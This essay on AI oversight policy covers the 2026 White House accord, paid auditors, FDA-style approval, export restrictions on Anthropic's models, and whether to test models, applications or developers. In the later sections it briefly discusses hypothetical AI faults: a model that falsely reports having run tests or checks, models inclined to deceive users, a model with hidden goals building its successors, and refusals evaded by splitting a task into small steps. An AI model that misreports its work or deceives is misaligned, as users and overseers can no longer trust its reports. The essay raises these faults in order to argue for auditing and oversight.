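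Private auditors are about to get a larger role. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, whose president made the comparison with milk, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees everything. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

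In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards are in place, and the standards will be the companies' own. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

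The accord still improves on self-testing, since it commits six rival companies to letting in an outside auditor. But it falls well short of the audits that Brundage and colleagues have in mind. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the company can presumably replace the auditor it hires. Enron also had an outside auditor and a board, and neither stopped its accounting fraud.

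### Paying the testers

Credit-rating agencies are another bad precedent, because before the 2008 financial crisis the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this arrangement to a plan that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July 2026. He wants a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds and a federal agency supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States.

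FINRA guards against industry capture by giving public members more board seats than industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that public members can also develop conflicts of interest. It proposes that AI companies pay only for shared testing tools, and that no industry money go towards deciding what "safe" means.

Auditors in other fields protect their independence partly by having many clients. Their rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. AI auditors would find it hard to spread their fees this widely because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that served only the six signatories of the accord would get about 17 per cent of its fees from the average client, and would need a good deal of other business to get below the limit.

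Brundage and colleagues would rather auditors were paid by insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator than by the companies they audit. They admit that there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work, and they don't choose among them. Insurers look the most promising, because an insurer that relies on a lenient auditor loses its own money. UL began with funding from insurers. But some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer that won't cover a catastrophe has no reason to pay anyone to prevent it.

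Hadfield and Clark propose a system of licensed private regulators, which they call regulatory markets. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and licenses private firms to regulate towards it. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these firms. The firms write the detailed rules, decide how to check compliance, and compete for clients. A firm could attract clients by being lenient, as Andersen in effect did, but the government checks the results and can revoke its licence.

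The licence makes this much better than simply letting companies hire an auditor. But the government has to measure outcomes, which is feasible for common harms such as fraud. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a lax regulator and a strict one would have identical records until it happened. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods instead, which would take much of the expertise the system was meant to let it do without. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be choosing a regulator.

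### Finding testers and trusting them with secrets

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety tests of frontier AI. Many of the other experts work for the developers or own shares in them. Nobody could currently supply the most demanding kind of audit if every developer asked for it.

The shortage of auditors may not last, since testing laboratories multiplied once manufacturers had to have their goods tested. In the meantime, large accounting firms could subcontract the technical work to specialists, and academic researchers could train as auditors. A developer's former employees could help with narrow technical questions without leading an audit. The danger is that if audits are required before there are enough competent auditors, weak ones will hand out certificates anyway. In the used-car example, good sellers were no better off with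 a mechanic who passed half the lemons than with no mechanic.

Companies also have good reasons to keep outsiders away from their models and data, which are valuable to competitors and foreign spies. Other industries let outsiders see sensitive material under confidentiality agreements and in secure rooms. When one company considers buying another, for example, a separate team that is barred from commercial decisions may examine the sensitive documents. AI auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, and publish a summary with a statement that it fairly reflects what they saw.

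A government tester that holds unreleased models from every leading company would be one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage, as the Council on Foreign Relations article says, and some of its findings would be state secrets. That can justify withholding the details of a dangerous capability, but it is a poor reason to hide the whole procedure, as the White House has done with its testing framework, which only participating companies may see.

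### Political control

A state tester may be independent of the industry but not of the government. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president, so a new AI regulator would too. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that a testing agreement between the Commerce Department and Anthropic might run into trouble because the Pentagon and the company were in court over whether the Pentagon could declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company in that position could reasonably wonder whether a bad test result reflected problems with its model or its dispute with the government.

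Gadinis proposes copying the bodies that write accounting standards. The accounting profession set up an international committee in 1973 and ran it for a quarter of a century. After the American securities regulator refused to recognize the committee's rules, the profession gave up control. From 2001 the board's members worked full time, cut their ties with their firms and drew salaries from a foundation that they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. For AI, a similar board would write the standard and private auditors would check each company against it.

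Brundage and colleagues also want an overseer of auditors, because a standards board does not stop an auditor from doing a sloppy job. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. An equivalent for AI could repeat a sample of audits, fine bad auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments would share the power to appoint and remove its board, so that no single government could control it.

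The accounting overseer's record is mixed. Its inspectors have repeatedly criticized auditors for carelessness and for ticking boxes in ways that could miss larger problems, even two decades after reforms meant to prevent this. An overseer can expose bad audits and punish some of the auditors responsible, but an auditor paid by the company it audits still has a reason to be lenient.

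## Drug approval as a model for releasing AI

An auditor who finds a dangerous fault in a model can refuse to vouch for it, but the developer may still release it. Some people who want a stronger check look to approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a government body has judged the evidence and approved it. The Food and Drug Administration regulates new drugs this way in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) attributes the strength of approval regulation to two powers used together. The regulator can make a company run tests, and it can use the results to forbid the next step.

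Approval usually differs from testing, certification and audit in that a company may not sell a product that the checker refuses. A drug company may not sell a drug that the FDA has refused, but a company may usually sell a washing machine without a safety mark, or an AI model that has done badly in an audit or a voluntary government test. Children's toys come close to needing approval because a laboratory has to pass them, but the maker hires the laboratory, and no official weighs the evidence on each toy.

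### How a drug gets approved

A company with a promising molecule first studies it in the laboratory and in animals, mainly to learn at what dose it becomes poisonous. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which may begin if the agency does not object within 30 days.

The trials have three phases. In Phase I, researchers test for basic toxicity, usually in 20 to 100 healthy volunteers. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug, so that researchers can see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase III typically enrols 300 to 3,000 patients. Researchers randomly assign them to the new drug or a comparison, such as a placebo, and compare the groups' outcomes.

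The company must state what the drug is for, and the FDA weighs benefits against risks for that use. A drug that makes patients' hair fall out might be acceptable for leukaemia but not for headaches. The company submits a huge dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, and the agency's doctors, chemists and statisticians usually spend most of a year reviewing it. They can approve the drug, turn it down or ask for more evidence. They also approve the label, which sets out the stated use, the dose and the known risks. The company may promote the drug only for that use, although doctors may prescribe it for others.

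Even a large trial misses rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, because at that rate the trial would have had only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases. A drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 20,000 could easily pass. The FDA therefore collects reports of side effects after approval, and it can order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Regulation after approval works less well than regulation before it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Companies work harder on a trial when they can't sell the drug until the trial is finished.

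### Two disasters

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones, but companies could sell new drugs without permission. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, describes what this led to in 1937. Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, made a liquid version, mainly for children, of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous before the company sent out 633 shipments. Watkins had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people before the FDA could retrieve the remaining supply.

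Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But a company could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, kept finding it incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children in other countries and, by the count in *Certified Safe*, 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

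The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to review a drug and required proof that it works as well as proof that it is safe. They also ended the rule that let a drug reach the market simply because the agency had run out of time. Thalidomide had stayed off American shelves mainly because one stubborn official got around that rule.

### The case for copying it

On October 6, 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called for an approval process for AI similar to the one for drugs. According to iFeng's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton argued on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes a great deal of work and roughly a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that the idea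 had come up at a closed briefing for American senators that Hinton attended. It also reports that he does not want to halt AI because it is already too valuable in science and medicine.

The psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like regime for AI in 2023, before Shibu (2026) called the idea new in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Brad Smith's demand for government sign-off before release is another version of the idea.

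The main attraction of approval is that it shifts the burden of proof to the developer. At present, when the evidence about a model is unclear, the developer may release it, and anyone who objects has to show that it is dangerous. Approval regulation would keep such a model off the market. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, drew this lesson from the FDA in 2024. It also stressed that a regulator with a veto can get companies to produce information that would not otherwise exist, whereas a disclosure law only reveals what they already know. Massengill, for example, did not know in 1937 that its elixir was poisonous, so a disclosure law would not have revealed the danger.

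Carpenter and Ezell explain why the veto has this effect. The regulator probably demands stronger evidence than the company would demand of itself, so the company runs more tests, using the regulator's methods. Drug companies also earn most of their profit from new products, so they will soon need the regulator's consent again, and a reputation for careless or misleading applications could delay them by years. Frontier developers depend on new models at least as heavily, so this incentive should carry over to AI rather well.

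*Certified Safe* turns the idea into a procedure, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs more than on drug approval. It would apply to any model whose planned training uses more computation than some large threshold:

1. Before training, the developer gets an authorization, for which it supplies details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities will grow, and proof of agreed safety and security measures.
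2. While the regulator monitors the training, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets out where and how the developer may release it, with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

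The proposal cites aviation as evidence that such a process works, since American commercial flying had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That count leaves out both 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

The scheme's great strength is that it starts before training, when a refusal costs least. Its weak point is the list of requirements. *Certified Safe* says that two of the main challenges are writing a list that is specific, testable and complete, and designing reliable experiments to go with it. It also urges policymakers to start defining readiness for release now, so that approval can work later. Hinton's timetable is much shorter. He guesses that only a year or two may remain before the situation becomes far worse, because companies already use AI to improve AI. That is a reason to start at once, but a single large drug trial can take about that long.

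### Where AI differs from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell ask what conditions drug approval needs in order to work, and whether frontier AI meets them. The first is that the regulator must know clearly what it is approving. A drug regulator approves a molecule, and every patient who takes the drug takes the same molecule, so thousands of patients' experiences provide evidence about one thing. AI models are much less stable. Customers as well as developers can fine-tune a finished model (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that lets it take actions, and either can change how dangerous it is. A regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product that needs its own approval, and how much an accident with one version counts against the others. Requiring approval for every adjustment would create an endless backlog, but if no adjustment needed approval, the approved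 version would soon be one that nobody used.

Regulators also lack a good measure of which models are risky enough to need approval. Critics say the legal definitions in both America and Europe cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A rejected model is less safe than a rejected drug, because thieves could copy the model and use it, while few people would want to steal a failed molecule. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, as does *Certified Safe*.

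A second difference is in the industries and the institutions around them. Drug companies have departments for dealing with regulators, doctors decide who gets a prescription, and insurers rarely pay for unapproved treatments. Together they do much of the work of enforcing the FDA's rules. AI has no equivalent of the pharmacist who refuses to dispense a drug. Many of the companies that deploy AI did not develop it, and they may change a model's risks by adding or removing safeguards, yet they often lack the developer's expertise and its private information about how the model works.

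The most serious mismatch is in how well the harms are understood. Toxicologists have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and can define it, detect it with a blood test and estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death. A Phase III trial is informative because researchers mostly know what to count. For frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two deeper kinds of ignorance. In the first, the uncertainty described by the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid may be an example. In the second, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, people can't even list all the possible events. Carpenter and Ezell also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

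Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, helps with the first kind of ignorance more than the second. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to bank stress tests, in which a bank calculates whether it would survive an imagined crisis. American regulators ran stress tests on the big mortgage firms before 2008 but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell are equally wary of giving imagined disasters too much weight. Someone can always imagine that a model will end the world, and a regulator that treated such stories as decisive would approve nothing.

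A regulator must also be able to verify that the tests took place. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, registries and outside statisticians. AI developers mostly run their tests internally and document them inconsistently. Monitoring powerful private firms can take a lot of labour. American government agencies, for example, employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

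Finally, AI risks can spread across borders in a way most drug risks do not. A bad drug on sale in one country mainly hurts patients there. A dangerous model from a country with lax rules could be used against computers anywhere, so refusing approval in the US would only partly protect Americans. Developers might also move to wherever approval was cheapest. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines. Regulators may be able to detect unapproved training, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power in large data centres, whose owners could notice and report it. This advantage will shrink if better methods let small groups build dangerous models with much less computing power.

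### What could still work

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to an approval system for AI are enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. Conditions were also poor for regulating drugs in 1906, and modern drug approval took most of a century to develop, alongside pharmacology, statistics and the randomized trial. In their view, lighter rules could build up similar knowledge about AI. Regulators would learn from registration who is developing what, and from incident reports which harms actually occur.

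Drug regulators also use surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcomes people care about. For example, a trial might measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. AI testers do something similar when they use a model's score on a hacking exercise as a sign of the damage it could do to real computers. Cancer researchers can eventually compare tumour shrinkage with deaths, and they sometimes discover that the surrogate was misleading. AI testers can't check a hacking score this way because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with.

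The history of drug regulation also gives some reason to hope that countries won't keep undercutting one another's safety standards. European regulators once accepted weaker trials and less documentation than the FDA did, but Europe then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider it the stricter of the two. Still, drug regulators learned a good deal from disasters, and they were able to because each disaster was limited. Carpenter and Ezell concede that waiting to learn this way is a flawed approach to AI, because if the worst AI risks are real, the first one to materialize might leave no chance to write the equivalent of the 1938 Act.

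### Delay, capture and large firms

Opponents of approval regulation think it would do harm even if these problems were solved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued since 2023 that licensing AI would delay useful products, help the industry capture its regulator and protect large companies from competition with small ones.

Delaying a good product harms the people it would have helped. An official who approves a harmful drug may be called before a congressional committee, but patients who die waiting for a good one seldom learn that it existed, so regulators have reason to be too cautious. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Later researchers found a smaller decline in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness, so the law probably caused some of the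 American decline but not all of it. A delay of a few months would matter more for AI than for drugs, because a new model may be obsolete within a year, while a good drug sells for decades.

The worry that approval would favor large firms is also sound. Google could afford a billion dollars of testing, the figure Hinton used to show how seriously America takes drug safety, but that expense would bankrupt most start-ups. *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who have publicly supported approval regulation, and a suspicious reader might take this as a sign that their firms would gain from it. The conflict between approval and competition is hard to avoid. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work only in an industry with few firms, since a regulator can't watch hundreds. A threshold that exempts smaller models would help, as long as the dangerous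 models are also the expensive ones.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that an agency with a veto could punish companies the government dislikes, which it considers especially dangerous for AI because models produce speech. Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but after the events of summer 2026 it concluded that the United States had ended up with something worse.

### The summer of 2026

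On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to PBS, he had called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked an earlier draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The final order gave officials until August 1 to design a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. A clause says this may not be interpreted as authorizing mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

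The scheme concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Alston & Bird, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which models it covers. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted how extensive a pre-release review process it created. The order was not approval regulation, because a company could still sell a model if the reviewer objected.

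Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", and DW adds that it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had responded by shutting off the models for everyone, including Americans.

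The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The formal notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk of their reaching people who should not have them. Neither explanation included a threshold that another developer could use. According to Cato, Fable came back with new safeguards that limited its abilities and more often passed requests to weaker models. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Cato describes a delayed release.

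Cato calls this a licensing system in disguise. It argues that a formal regime would at least have to give public reasons, allow appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. Anthropic had to negotiate in private. By Cato's account, the company said officials had helped test the model and assured it that the model was safe, and the government later justified its order with verbal evidence and no expert report.

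The news reports support Cato on the main facts, but two of its inferences go too far. It blames the shutdown on the evaluation process set up by the June order, but the shutdown came seven weeks before the deadline for designing that process and used a separate power. It also concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. If Anthropic had already tested its model with officials, the episode instead shows that cooperating gave the company no protection, which is perhaps more damaging to a voluntary scheme.

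It was not approval regulation in the FDA's sense either. Anthropic did not need permission to release its models, and the government stepped in only afterwards, much as federal officials could remove a drug from sale under the 1906 Act. The department had a veto over two products for the 18 days that the order lasted, but it had never told companies what evidence would satisfy it, whereas a drug company that the FDA turns down knows which trial it failed.

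Cato wants Congress to replace these improvised powers with a law limited to significant risks. Writing the criteria for such a law would be hard, for the reasons Carpenter and Ezell give. Congress could more easily give companies a right of appeal when the government withholds a model, and require the government to publish its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker. Congress could take both steps before there is a reliable test of whether a model is safe.

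## Whether to test the model, the application or the company

A product test needs an object with clear boundaries and an intended use. A washing machine has both, since it fits in a laboratory and is meant for washing clothes. A drug also has both, but Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI can meet this condition. An AI tester could test at least three things. The first is the model itself, though it is not obviously the right choice. The second is an application, meaning a product or service that uses the model for some purpose, with its own instructions, tools and users. The third is the company that develops the model.

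### One model in three applications

A developer might rent the same model to three customers. A publisher uses it in a homework helper for twelve-year-olds, a clinic uses it in a medical adviser that answers patients' questions, and a software firm uses it in a coding agent that can log in to the firm's servers and make changes.

Suppose the model makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 steps, and that answering a question takes one step. The homework helper occasionally gives a child the wrong date for a battle, and a teacher probably corrects it. If the medical adviser answers 10,000 questions a day, about ten patients a day get bad advice. The coding agent works through long jobs in which each step builds on the last. If a job takes 200 steps and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

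1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

and that mistake could be deleting the customer database. Someone who tested only the model would report the same error rate for all three.

The applications also differ in what counts as a mistake, so no single pass mark for the model would suit all three. The coding agent should finish the job it is given, but a homework helper that completes a child's assignment has helped the child cheat. The medical adviser must be able to tell a parent how many painkillers are dangerous, while the homework helper has little reason to.

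Testing each application separately avoids these problems. A tester can check whether the homework helper gives hints, whether the adviser sends people with chest pain to hospital, and whether the agent can reach the customer database. According to the AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI*, drug-style checks also suit applications best, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause.

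### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask them to click on a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't include in the prompt. To guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help spread disinformation, because a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

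Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the point where an attacker uses its output. Email scanners, for example, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Red teaming can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, but it can't separate models that can be misused from those that can't, because all of them can. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that discovered a powerful way to misuse its own model might be unable to prevent it, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

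The title overstates the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their reasoning applies less strongly to accidents. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also think it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on bad medical or legal advice. Their argument fits the homework helper well, since the model lacks the context to identify a question as homework, but it only partly fits the medical adviser.

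Two months later, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the application or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that work on making models safer was not useless.

AI agents have since made accidents more important. In the phishing example, the model only writes text and a person does the harm, whereas a coding agent can delete a database itself. A paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others, described by Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Two coding agents may each fail at a tenth of their tasks, but if one always fails at the same kind of task, its owner can learn not to give it that work.

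The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* argues for testing the application, using the example of a system that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however clever the model inside it is. Such restrictions do limit what a model can do, but few valuable applications are so narrow. The software firm wants an agent that can do many things on its servers, and every restriction that makes the agent safer also makes it less useful.

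Regulating applications can also be a heavy burden, because there are far more applications than frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to things like jobs, loans or health care. On the paper's reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

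### The electric motor

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering very large models. It would have required developers to submit plans for testing their models and preventing "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to take reasonable care to avoid such harms. The state could have sued developers for damages if they failed. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

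Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, had urged the veto in Time. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor, and that no motor maker can guarantee that nobody will use its motors in a bomb. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng calls the motor a technology, which people can apply in many ways, and the blender an application, which meets a particular need. He thinks the law should regulate only applications.

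Component makers do have duties, although Ng is right about the bomb. The independently tested vacuum cleaner battery that Miles Brundage described to Fortune might also go into a drill or a toy. A laboratory can test it separately because overheating is a known hazard in any product that uses it. Laboratories also certify electric motors for hazards such as overheating and electric shock. They usually attach conditions to a component's certificate, such as a maximum operating temperature, and then test the finished appliance as well. American courts similarly hold a component's maker liable if the part itself was defective, but generally not just because someone built a dangerous product from a sound part.

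SB 1047 was also closer to this ordinary rule than Ng suggested, because it required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. His complaint that developers found the requirements ambiguous was fairer, because AI developers, unlike battery makers, had no settled practice for which tests a careful company runs.

The comparison also fails because a model might give a bomb-maker expertise they lack, whereas a motor provides only rotation. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask about the model's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with older models, search engines and other tools. This is worth asking about each kind of misuse, but the answers go out of date. In 2024 they considered the marginal risk of openly released models low for finding software flaws, but two years later OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face.

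### Faults that come with the model

A fault that the model brings to every application corresponds to an overheating battery. Suppose the developer's model sometimes reports having checked something when it hasn't. The homework helper then cites a book it never consulted, the medical adviser describes two drugs as safe together without looking them up, and the coding agent reports that its program passed tests it never ran. Each customer might notice the problem separately and add a warning to its instructions, but only the developer can retrain the model, unless it has released the parameters for others to modify.

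For this reason, Brundage and colleagues would audit developers first. One improvement to a model can benefit every application built on it, and an audit of a company that builds on the model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training may give a model a tendency to deceive people, which its users have little ability to detect, so it would make little sense to leave users to manage the risk that an AI system might defraud them.

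It is less clear which models to test, or under what conditions. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which did better than earlier models largely because it used more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The same model also performs better with more time to think, so a tester has to decide how much to allow. A law could instead cover any model that shows dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

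### Risks that belong to the company

Even a perfect test of one model can mislead people about its developer. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a test of one part as if it showed whether the whole is safe.

An auditor may examine only the best-behaved system. The developer in the example might pass an audit of the model it rents out while its own staff use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may carry it out inside an agent that divides the work into many small steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe. A company may also secure its public service but fail to protect the model's parameters well. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor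 tested. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

Ordinary product testing is hardest to apply to models that a company uses only internally, because there is no product. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, or one whose model has hidden goals and helps to build its successors. A law that covers sales would not apply to either. To find such uses, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing hardware, who makes decisions about safety, and whether staff cut corners.

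Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. American law therefore regulates banks largely as companies. For AI, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development. Both are also among the auditing paper's many coauthors, so the two papers are not independent support for the same idea.

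The United States is moving in this direction. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three states with laws on developers' safety frameworks, and Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

An audit of the company can't replace the other tests. A well-managed developer could supply a sound model to a clinic that gives it bad instructions, and a spending threshold would miss a small firm that found a cheap way to build something dangerous. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk uses need their own checks. It would be sensible to make whoever can find and fix a fault responsible for it. The clinic would be responsible for how its AI adviser treats patients and the developer for faults in the model, while outside auditors would look for dangers inside the developer that customers can't see.

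### When a tested product changes

Suppose an outside laboratory tests the clinic's AI medical adviser in March. In April the clinic connects it to patients' records. In May the developer replaces the model with a newer one, and in June the clinic fine-tunes that model on its own doctors' letters. The product keeps the same name throughout, but the laboratory's findings may no longer apply to it. Smaller changes can also matter, such as a looser filter or a new rule for choosing which of several models answers a question.

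In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) asks how anyone could predict what an AI system will do with a tool that did not exist when the system was certified. Stoica would keep pre-release testing as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use. Stoica might profit from such a rule as chair of Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, but the difficulty with new tools is real.

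The Consumer Product Safety Commission advises retesting goods after relevant changes. Engineers can follow this advice because they know which changes matter: a new motor might make a washing machine's casing leak current, but a new colour won't. AI developers can't yet sort their changes as confidently, because a small adjustment to a model can alter its behaviour in ways nobody thought to test for.

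Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model's version, its safety settings and the way people reach it. The certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade if any of these changed materially. Connecting the adviser to patients' records would require a new review of the adviser but not of the homework helper, while a new model would affect all three applications. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, examine new models when they appeared, and use software to watch for daily changes in behaviour. The proposal's weak point is that experts have not agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should require a new certificate.

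Fine-tuning also makes it less clear who the maker is, because since June the clinic has in effect made part of the product itself. The forum essay *The Factory Gate Fallacy* notes that under European law, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the same duties as its original provider. The essay also cites 2011 guidance that told American banks to manage the risk of errors in the mathematical models they use, including those they bought from someone else. The clinic could do something similar on a small scale by rerunning a fixed set of patients' questions after every change. That would catch some new faults, but the clinic would need to know when the developer has changed the model.

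## What a product is tested against, and what a learned system lacks

A clinic that reruns the same set of patient questions after every change to its AI system must decide for itself which answers pass. A laboratory that tests washing machines can look up the pass criteria in a published standard, which even specifies the voltage at which the technician takes a measurement.

### One requirement for a washing machine

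In February 2023, a laboratory in Guangzhou spent about a week testing a white Hisense washer-dryer to represent four models that differed only in colour. DEKRA's 157-page *Test Report IEC 60335-2-7, IEC 60335-2-11* (2023) includes a line on leakage current, the small current that escapes from the wiring into the metal casing and could give someone a shock if the earth wire failed.

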